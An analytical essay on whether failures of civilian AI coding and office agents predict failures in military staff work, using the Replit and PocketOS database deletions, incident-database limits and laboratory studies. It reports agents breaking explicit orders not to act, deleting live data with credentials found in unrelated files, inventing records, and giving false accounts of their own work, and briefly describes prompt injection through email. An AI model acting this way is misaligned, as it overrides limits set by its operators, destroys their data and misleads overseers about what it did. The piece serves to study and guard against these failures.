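# What Civilian AI Agent Failures Predict for Military Use

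## AI agents, their errors, and what it takes to predict from them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and do office work. Some have failed publicly by deleting live company databases, inventing company policy and acting on websites they should not have used. Armed forces are now using similar software for planning, logistics and intelligence. Whether the civilian failures predict military ones depends on a few quantities that news stories about the failures mostly leave out.

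There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to *AI Agents* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the report's customer-service example shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can answer a question about an order, while an agent can go into the company's other software and process the return. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed a stricter test to decide which products to catalogue. To qualify, a product had to have some autonomy, pursue high-level goals, cope with vague instructions and directly affect the world. In practice this meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction and having write access to a computer. Write access changes the risk because it lets an agent do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts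 on its output.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In its example, an agent files expenses from a business trip. It transcribes a photo of each receipt, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the model receives the rejection as more text, and the agent's next step depends on it. The agent might ask the employee whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

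Anthropic divides an AI agent into the model, the tools, the environment (the files and systems it can reach) and the "harness" (the instructions and guardrails around the model). Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and what it may use them on. Memory is the record of earlier steps. The model itself retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software includes this record in each new call.

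That feedback also carries errors from one step to the next. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In a chatbot's answer, it has an effect only if somebody believes it. In an agent's loop, a made-up hotel rate at step two becomes the input to step three, and by step five it may be in a filed claim. Agents also make mistakes that involve no false statement, such as filing the right claim under the wrong person's name.

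### Written instructions and enforced limits

If the employee wants to see every claim before it goes in, they could tell the agent never to submit anything without confirmation. This is a written instruction, a rule that the model receives as text along with the receipts, the expense policy and everything else it is processing. The instruction makes an unconfirmed submission less likely, but nothing in the software prevents one.

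The other way is to change a setting. Anthropic's apps let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. If submission needs approval, the software holds the claim until a person approves it, regardless of what the model outputs. This is an enforced limit, a restriction built into permissions or software. Anthropic's term "harness" covers both written instructions and enforced limits, and people often blur the two when they talk about agents, although "we told it not to" describes only a written instruction.

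A second weakness of written instructions is that other people can write them too. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent has to read, such as an email containing an order to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but concedes that even all its safeguards together are no guarantee. An agent without permission to send email can't forward the messages, however persuasive the instruction is.

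Enforced limits cover only the actions that somebody thought to restrict, and people switch them off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent's work overall. That may be right, but an approval setting guarantees only that the user clicks, not that they check the action, and Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

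### What a military staff does, and what it is handing over

A commander makes the decisions, and staff officers gather the information, draft the plans and write the orders. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual since replaced, gives a fair picture of the staff's work. One cell of officers plans beyond the current order, another follows the operation under way, and the staff as a whole keeps to a daily cycle of shift briefings, status reports and amended orders. Much of this work is clerical, which is why people use software for it.

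The most detailed account of the handover comes from three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools to extract tasks and deadlines from a higher headquarters' order, structure the mission analysis, turn a planner's spoken walkthrough into a formatted order, keep timelines and drafts consistent, and generate awkward questions about the plan. A twenty-minute talk at the map became a draft brigade order half an hour later. The officers devised the courses of action (worked-out options for carrying out the mission) themselves. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a less reserved approach, in which the Army's research laboratory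 is trying out an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT with soldiers.

The US military has moved from exercises to real operations. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, had a bot pick out and summarise the diplomatic cables that affected its work. The command also used AI to produce a daily summary of movements and delays. Its chief data and AI officer told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that this took about 15 seconds, where four or five people had needed hours. Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team made of agents, including network analysts, according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, lets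 all of its roughly three million personnel build their own assistants on its GenAI.mil platform, according to its announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes going further and replacing today's large staffs with smaller ones built around AI.

Most of the staff work in these examples is drafting and summarising. The tools produce documents, and some would not qualify as agents under the write-access test. An officer must still act on a document before any troops move, so much depends on how carefully that officer reads it.

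### From a civilian failure to a military prediction

A civilian failure supports a forecast about a military headquarters only if the same cause is present there and the error would get past whoever is checking. The forecast also needs a new estimate of the harm, because a logistics officer can learn almost nothing about military harm from civilian losses such as a refund or a weekend spent restoring backups.

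The cause is often the easiest of these to establish. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) compared two students using AI agents with a conventional staff of 14 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College. The pair finished in two hours and the full staff in about five, but the pair's briefing lacked items such as risk assessments. Weist and Kepley traced the omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. People write incomplete instructions in both offices and command posts, so this cause should carry over to military use.

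The same AI error can be harmless or deadly, depending on who reads the draft. At Fort Polk, the AI output contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes, and plausible names, absent from the original order, for control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units). The section chiefs caught these errors, and nobody was harmed. The captains think any one of these errors, in a published order, could have led to a missed link-up or to troops firing on their own side.

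A simple formula puts these pieces together:

**expected harm = number of actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught error**

The error rate is the share of an agent's actions that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those wrong actions that a person or software stops or reverses before they do harm. As an invented example, suppose an agent processes 10,000 supply requests and gets 0.5% of them wrong, for a total of 50 errors. If checks catch 90% of the errors, 5 get through. If each of those costs $2,000 on average, the expected harm is $10,000.

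Because the terms multiply, a better agent does not necessarily cause less harm. In the invented example, if the error rate halves but headquarters responds by sending the agent four times as many requests, uncaught errors rise from 5 to 10. The terms also affect one another. Transportation Command's 15-second summary saves hours only if nobody repeats the count by hand, but repeating it is the most obvious way to catch a wrong count. Some of the time agents save can therefore come from skipping checks, which lowers the catch rate.

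The last term, the average harm per surviving error, needs the most care. It can hide a serious error among trivial ones, as when four of five surviving errors are misspelt place names and the fifth sends fuel to the wrong port. The surviving errors are also unlikely to be typical, because checkers find the glaring mistakes first and miss the plausible ones. If fifty headquarters run the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week, which would make the worst week much worse even if the expected harm stayed the same.

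### Why a list of incidents cannot give an error rate

Public records of AI failures are plentiful, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage, had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, and *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that the second number is missing. Newspapers report an agent that deletes a database but not one that updates a database correctly, so the total number of agent actions stays unknown. Five reported failures could therefore have occurred in a thousand actions or in a billion.

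Trends in incident counts are no safer to predict from. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons an incident count can rise: people report more, people use AI more, or each use does more harm. We can't determine which of these is responsible from a rising count alone.

Even the numerator, the count of incidents, is unreliable. In October 2025 the database held about 5,300 reports but only 1,200 distinct incidents (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026), and media-based records of this kind under-represent minor events. A single entry can also stand for thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They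 estimated that those entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations.

Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators know how many miles the cars drive and companies must report collisions. This data can be used to test how well news-based incident records work on their own. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the periods of higher and lower risk that a statistical model inferred from the incident database with those in California's mandatory reports. The agreement was 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Experts who read the same incident data did better and found shifts that the model had missed. Incident records are therefore worth reading closely, although they are nearly useless for counting. They show that a failure can happen, often how it happened, and the minimum harm so far.

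Some companies do have the missing denominator. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved somewhere, and 0.8%, or around 8,000, looked irreversible. The data cover one provider, nearly half the calls were software engineering, and the study did not measure how many of the actions were wrong. The 73% figure also doesn't measure how often humans catch errors, since they may be approving everything. Other developers publish less. Staufer and colleagues found no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields for the 30 agents in their index.

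None of the military figures available so far gives an error rate either. Pentagon officials reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, but a use case could involve ten actions or ten million. The 60% score that Weist and Kepley gave their AI-written briefing measures how closely it matched the human staff's version, not how much of it was correct. The captains at Fort Polk list the kinds of error their section chiefs caught, but not how many there were or how many statements the chiefs checked. The list also can't include any errors the chiefs missed. To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, somebody has to plant known errors in the drafts or check every line afterwards, and it is far safer to do that in a training exercise than in a war.

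## Replit's deleted database and orders not to act

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it in plain language, deleted an app's live database after its user ordered it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, was posting about the project almost daily, so outsiders can follow this failure more closely than most. Armed forces also rely on orders not to act, such as the air defence order "weapons hold", which is similar enough to Lemkin's instruction to be worth comparing.

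### Lemkin's nine days with Replit

Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He wanted to find out whether a non-developer could build a commercial app this way, a practice known as "vibe coding". His first project was a service for matching founders with executives, he recalled in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

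He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Software companies often enforce a freeze with a setting that rejects changes, but Lemkin relied only on instructions. Heise online, a German technology site, reported from his screenshots that a file called replit.md contained standing instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first.

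Then the records disappeared, and Lemkin wrote in his first post about it that he suspected Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". The agent first reported that the database appeared empty and, after more questions, that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without permission. The command runs a script stored in the project. Scripts with this name usually change the database's tables to match their description in the code, which can destroy data that no longer fits. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Fortune reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed to users on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that he called this unacceptable.

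The agent also told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back a database and that every version was gone. This second error could have done more damage than the first, because a recoverable loss would have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and started again. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked after all. Masad, quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. The Stack, which was sceptical of the whole affair, pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

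The harm was modest. Lemkin said the data was real but the app was a demo, and he estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work. The next day he ordered another freeze, and the agent broke it seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. This second violation gets less attention than the deletion, but it is arguably better evidence of a lasting weakness, because a single violation could be a one-time error.

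At the time, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production. Lemkin knew that developers normally keep these apart but had not realised that Replit didn't. The following Monday, Replit released separate development and production databases in a test version, according to Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*. It also improved its restore tools, gave the agent access to the internal documentation and began work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit's current guide, *Development and production*, explains that the editor keeps using the development database after an app is published, so later changes in the editor do not directly modify live data. This enforced limit protects the live records but does not stop an agent from changing code during a freeze. SaaStr, in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges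 we hit vibe coding*, doubted that the planning mode would truly do that either.

### Did the agent invent records to hide the deletion?

OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, states that the loss was permanent, which is wrong because the rollback worked. Like some other accounts, it also states that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion. That claim doesn't fit what Lemkin posted at the time.

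On day 8 of the project, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data, fake reports and a false account of a software test. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts his discovery of the deletion on day 9. He described the roughly 4,000 invented people in a video posted to LinkedIn, which The Register describes as covering "other errors". On this evidence the fabrication probably came first, and Lemkin connected it with bugs. But the order isn't certain, because 20VC's podcast episode with Lemkin, *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), is dated 17 July, and SaaStr's write-up of it already mentions a deleted database. He may have found the deletion earlier than his posts suggest, or there may have been more than one deletion.

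SaaStr's own account says the agent tried to conceal the deletion but doesn't mention the 4,000 records. In a later podcast, Lemkin complained that the agent had hidden what it did and had used the passive voice, which would fit a message that a database "appears empty".

Lemkin famously said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", but it is unclear what "this" was. SaaStr connects the warnings with the code freeze, whereas The Register quotes them straight after mentioning the fictional people, so they may have been about making up data.

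A headquarters would need different precautions for each of these versions. If an agent fills gaps with invented entries, whoever checks the data should find many of them by spot-checking against the original source. But officers could not rely on any report an agent made about its own work if it fabricated records to hide its own mistake. The Replit case is good evidence that agents may invent entries to fill gaps, but weak evidence that they fabricate records to hide mistakes.

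### Why a clear prohibition can fail

The rule "no changes without explicit permission" was clear, but it was only a written instruction. By the second week of a project, such an instruction competes with a large amount of code, error messages, test results and newer requests from the user.

Prohibitions seem to suffer most from this. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models from seven companies in 4,416 trials, with simulated tools and conversations of different lengths. As conversations grew longer, the models became less likely to obey rules of the form "never do X" but kept following rules of the form "always do X". One plausible reason is that obeying an "always" rule leaves a fresh example in the transcript each time, while obeying a "never" rule leaves nothing. If that is right, an officer who checks that an agent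 still puts the correct heading on every report learns little about whether it will still obey an order not to send one.

The freeze also conflicted with the agent's job, because companies train and sell agents to finish tasks and a freeze requires them to leave visible problems alone. Lemkin theorized that the model would do almost anything to satisfy the user, and that its work got worse each time he repeated a request. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examines a related pattern, in which agents with an ordinary performance target knowingly break a constraint because doing so improves their score. Nobody in these tests attacks the agent or asks it to misbehave.

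*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) isolates the effect of pressure to finish a task. Its three computer operations tasks cannot be completed without breaking a documented rule, so the agent must either break the rule or stop short. The experiment independently varied whether the surrounding software pushed the agent to keep going and whether the user stayed engaged while it worked. Pressure from the software increased violations, and an engaged user reduced them. The same pressure improves results on ordinary capability tests, so a buyer who picks the agent with the best scores may also be picking the one least likely to stop.

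Blocking the command would have prevented the deletion, whatever led the agent to attempt it. But the agent had working access to the live database, and Replit had built no barrier to protect the records. This lack of protection is the only certain cause in Lemkin's case. We can only guess how much the long session or the pressure to finish contributed because, as The Stack noted, Lemkin never published his full prompts or the complete sequence of events.

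### The agent's confession

Many news reports filled that gap with the agent's own explanation. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent said yes. It wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had ignored all of his directives, and it called this a catastrophic failure. When asked to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100.

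The model retains nothing between calls, so it can only answer such a question by generating a plausible reply from the transcript, which includes the user's accusation. People who have broken something at work often write that they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same sentence whatever led to the command. Lemkin's question also contained most of the answer. If he is right that the model tends to say what will satisfy the user, an angry user should expect a grovelling confession whether or not it is accurate.

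Parts of the confession are also false or doubtful. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but the experiment was about nine days old. In the same conversation it wrongly said that the data couldn't be recovered. It described the freeze as protection designed to prevent this kind of damage, though the freeze couldn't have blocked anything. If the database really did look empty before the command ran, the command may have been a response to an earlier problem rather than its cause. Lemkin's later guide also gives an "exact" version of the agent's message that differs from the one in his screenshots.

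The confession is still useful as a lead, because an engineer can search the logs for the command named in it and check what the database contained a minute earlier. A military investigator should also treat an agent's explanation as a lead, and should save the logs before asking for one.

### How often agents break explicit rules

Laboratory tests count every trial, so they can show how often agents fail, which incident reports cannot. The most relevant test for a code freeze is *Concordat* (2026), which tested a rule much like Lemkin's. Customer-service agents had to get an explicit yes before changing anything, and simulated customers either cooperated or pressured them.

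With cooperative customers, agents running on Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, followed the rule in all 50 tasks. Under pressure, they broke it in 29 of 128 runs, or 23%. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks, or 26%. When the same models ran inside software that withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had agreed, unconfirmed changes fell to zero. In one set of Haiku runs, the model tried to make a change too early only once, and the software blocked it.

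The restricted Haiku agent completed seven fewer runs than the unrestricted one, though the difference could be due to chance. In 13 runs, only the unrestricted agent passed. In 11 of those, it broke the rule by making the change, while the restricted agent transferred the customer to a human. The experiment's benchmark counted those violations as successes. An armed force that compares products on task completion alone could also count rule violations as successes.

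A model's answers about a rule don't reliably show whether it will follow that rule when it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models with the same prompts and policies, with and without tools, in 1,500 generated scenarios. Without tools, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, followed the rules in ordinary scenarios but broke them in 76% of ambiguous ones. Both models are old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The gap between what a model writes about a rule and what it does with a tool is the more durable finding, and it is a reason not to approve a model for use based only on its answers to questions.

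In *CCTU* (2026), every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the test cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. But many of these constraints were limits on the number of tool calls or requirements for the final answer. An agent that makes six calls when the limit is five has broken an explicit rule, but this is much less serious than deleting a database.

Other tests concern limits that the user never stated. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and disturbed the surrounding system, for instance by installing software, in up to 53% of system tasks. The same model behaved very differently in different agent software. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. The agent deletes the rubbish, but also an old-looking file that holds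 the only copy of the production passwords. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests incomplete instructions of this kind and cites the 2026 PocketOS deletion as a real case. Clearer orders should help with such failures, but they would have done little for Lemkin, whose order was already clear.

These rates range from zero to nearly nine in ten, depending on the model, the rule and the pressure, so no single figure can be applied to a military headquarters. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful. Pressure, ambiguity and a push to finish all made violations more frequent, and all three are common in a wartime command post.

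### Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

A standing order called the weapons control status governs when air defence crews may fire. US joint doctrine defines three statuses. Under weapons free, a crew may fire at any target it has not positively recognised as friendly. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has recognised as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.

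Weapons hold resembles a code freeze because both are orders not to act until further notice, given to somebody who is able to act and whose job is normally to act. A hold also relies mostly on obedience. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile can still launch it during a hold, just as Replit's agent could still run its command during the freeze. Armed forces already depend on instructions that nothing mechanical enforces, so someone could reasonably ask why an agent should be held to a stricter standard.

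Part of the answer is how the order is passed on. An air defence commander sets the status, and it goes down the chain by voice or data link to crews who have trained on what it means. They acknowledge it, record it and brief the next shift on it, and it stands until someone with the authority changes it. Reading an order back catches mishearing, and a soldier will normally still know the order an hour later. An agent can also acknowledge an order and repeat it word for word, but its acknowledgement is just more text in the session, and is weak evidence of how much the rule will affect its actions two hundred steps later. Writing the rule somewhere permanent doesn't solve this either, as Lemkin's rule was in replit.md and the agent still broke it.

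The self-defence exception complicates the comparison. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and that the soldiers had fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If the Replit agent's confession is accurate, it was also misled, by a database that looked empty. Unlike the soldiers, it disobeyed an order, because Lemkin's freeze made no exception for emergencies. An agent whose orders included such an exception would have to decide when it applied, using data that might be wrong or, in a war, planted.

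The exception also rules out the simplest remedy, which is to remove the ability to act. Replit could cut its agent off from live data because a developer loses little by waiting, but a commander can't lock every launcher during a hold because a crew under attack has to be able to shoot back. Designers therefore settle for partial barriers. Patriot, for example, has an automatic mode, in which it engages qualifying targets unless an operator intervenes, and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to start each engagement. Beyond these barriers, restraint depends on training, supervision and the threat of court martial, and that threat would not deter a language model.

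The available evidence doesn't show whether soldiers obey such orders more reliably than agents, or by how much. The public record of friendly aircraft shot down, like the incident databases, counts failures but not the number of occasions when one could have happened. Soldiers also get tired and frightened, which agents do not.

Military staffs today use agents mostly to draft and summarise, so the nearest equivalent of Lemkin's freeze is an office rule, such as not sending an order until the commander has signed it, not altering supply requests after the cut-off, or not transmitting during radio silence. None of these rules needs a self-defence exception for the agent, so software can enforce them completely. If a headquarters puts such a rule only in the agent's instructions, the civilian evidence suggests that the agent will sometimes break it, and more often when the work is urgent and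 nobody is watching. If sending requires an officer's own account, the agent's attempt will fail. But an officer must then be available at all hours to release messages, and under enough pressure somebody will propose giving the agent the password.

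## The PocketOS deletion and whether an error can be undone

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The data was recovered, as it had been at Replit the year before, but this time recovery took two days, and for most of that time nobody could tell the founder whether it would happen. Recovering the data didn't undo the disruption to PocketOS's customers that weekend, although news reports tend to treat a recovered loss as a near miss.

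### Nine seconds on a Friday

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. His company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch (a login that the system did not accept). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

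For that it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he had no idea that it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The volume held the production database, and events then went as follows:

- Friday 24 April, afternoon: The agent sends one delete command. Nine seconds later the database is gone, apparently along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.
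- Within ten minutes: Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replies that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".
- Saturday 25 April: Renters arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them. PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup. Crane spends the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.
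- More than 30 hours after the deletion: Crane publishes his post. Railway still can't tell him whether it can recover the rest.
- Sunday 26 April: Cooper and Crane get in touch directly, and Railway restores the data about half an hour later.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the Sunday recovery. Crane had been waiting 30 hours when he wrote, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes that wait as a 30-hour outage, although his customers were working again by then, with three months of bookings missing. The Computing article puts the full recovery at two days.

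Engineers measure a recovery by its recovery time, which is how long it takes to get a working system back, and its recovery point, which is how old the restored data is. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* tells customers to measure both in a practice restore. PocketOS's first recovery was fairly quick but had a recovery point of three months. The second apparently brought everything back. That restore took about 30 minutes, so PocketOS spent nearly all of the two days waiting for somebody who could start it.

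### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. Railway's system let a single command delete a production disk without asking for confirmation, it stored the backups on the same disk they were meant to protect, and its tokens authorized any operation. He criticizes Cursor for relying on text that the model was supposed to obey as its protection.

Like Lemkin, he asked the agent to explain itself, and the confession he got is no better as evidence than the Replit one. But in it the agent quoted a rule that forbade destructive *git* commands (git is a tool that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. Any engineer would see that the rule's purpose did, but nobody can list every destructive command in advance.

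Railway's account comes from Abdelwahab, one of its engineers, who writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the system treated the agent's request like one from any automated script with a valid token. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab also says that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and made a broad token the easiest to end up with.

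Crane says there were no scoped tokens. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Railway's settings limited where a token worked, while Crane wanted limits on what it could do. Either kind of limit might have saved the database, since a token confined to staging would probably not have reached production, and a token confined to web domains could not have deleted a disk anywhere.

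An outside analysis, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), scores the incident for insurers. It gives the controls a zero on two counts because no technical limit stopped the operator from directing the agent at production systems or the agent from using destructive powers nobody had asked it to use.

The stray token was bad luck, but other agents have also used credentials they came across. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's password in a database and gave agents restricted accounts. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected a request. The rate was low partly because many agents never saw the password. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20. All the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so these rates may not hold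 for a model like Opus 4.6. Still, a headquarters that restricts its agents' accounts but leaves passwords in shared folders has the same security weakness as PocketOS.

### Why the data came back

Railway makes what it calls disaster backups whether or not the customer has set up any backups, and keeps them away from its main sites in case hardware fails or a datacentre is lost. Abdelwahab adds that the ordinary backups only looked unavailable, because the delete command had removed their entries from the customer's view. Crane couldn't have known this, and it didn't help him for two days.

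The agent did nothing to make the recovery possible. It took no copy before deleting the data and had no means of getting it back. Railway had built the offsite copies to guard against fires and broken disks, and Stripe had its own records because it processes payments. Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. At DataTalks.Club, a coding agent deleted a production database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026, and Amazon's support staff found an internal snapshot a day later.

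That is normal for today's agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an operator can always cut an agent's working memory back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of its effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability it found, and undoing outside effects such as a payment or a deletion as rarer still.

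PocketOS also seems to have been lucky. On 13 April, eleven days before the deletion, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command, and asked whether Railway had any copy. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everybody, a copy of that database should have existed too. Perhaps the employee didn't know about it, or perhaps Railway used those backups only in exceptional cases. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A logistics officer can't plan on a recovery that depends on getting the chief executive's attention.

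Other companies have been less fortunate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish competition show in October 2026. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

Kaya and colleagues measured how much difference the recovery layer makes by giving the same agents the same tasks on nine database systems. With default permissions, agents destroyed protected records in 66 of 432 trials on MySQL and 62 of 432 on Cassandra. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the researchers recovered everything from those snapshots. On MySQL all 66 losses were permanent, although the researchers had cleared a change log that might have helped on a real server.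 On ClickHouse, which lets users restore a table for 480 seconds after it is dropped, recovery reduced the number of losses from 68 to 17.

In more than half of the permanent losses across the nine systems (215 of 392), the agent deleted only a backup copy and left the original records intact. Sometimes a literal reading of the task called for this. In other trials, the user had asked the agent to free up disk space, and the backup was the easiest thing to remove. Deleting a backup does no immediate harm, so the mistake is easy to miss, but if the original records are deleted later, they can't be recovered.

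### Railway's 48-hour delay and its gaps

Within days Railway changed its programming interface so that every deletion becomes final only after 48 hours. When a customer deleted a volume by mistake on 5 May, *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026) advised looking for an emailed link that would restore it, whereas antjanlaban had been told three weeks earlier that nothing would help.

Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" was too strong. On 7 May, in *Production Data Loss*, a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume. The customer was told on Railway's forum that the 48 hours applied if they had deleted the old volume, but that there was "unfortunately no path forward" if they had *wiped* it. Railway still warns in its guide that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. An undo option is also little help to people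 who have never practised using it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another customer was well inside the 48 hours but could not work out how to open the deleted data.

### How long somebody has to notice

An action's undo window is the period afterward when someone can still reverse it. A small invented example shows how much the window's usefulness depends on how fast people notice mistakes.

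Suppose that errors take 30 minutes on average to notice, and that the chance of noticing one in the next minute stays the same however long it has been there. The chance that somebody notices within a window *w* is then:

**chance of noticing in time = 1 − exp(−w / 30 minutes)**

This gives about 0.5% for the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took, 23% for ClickHouse's 480 seconds, 28% for ten minutes, and very nearly 100% for 48 hours. Somebody watching the agent's screen would therefore almost never have stopped the PocketOS deletion halfway. To prevent that sort of loss, a company has to block the command beforehand or keep the data recoverable afterwards.

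The person also needs time to reverse the error. If a repair takes five minutes, a ten-minute window leaves only five minutes to notice the error, and the chance of noticing it in time falls from 28% to 15%.

The formula overstates the benefit of long windows because some errors take much longer to notice than others. People quickly notice a missing production database, and Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A wrong part number on a supply order may go unnoticed until a mechanic opens the crate two weeks later. If one error in ten is this slow to surface, a 48-hour window catches about 90% of errors, and doubling the window adds almost nothing. A supervisor also can't rely on the agent to report its errors. In at least 20% of the damaging trials run by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of permitted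 steps before writing its report.

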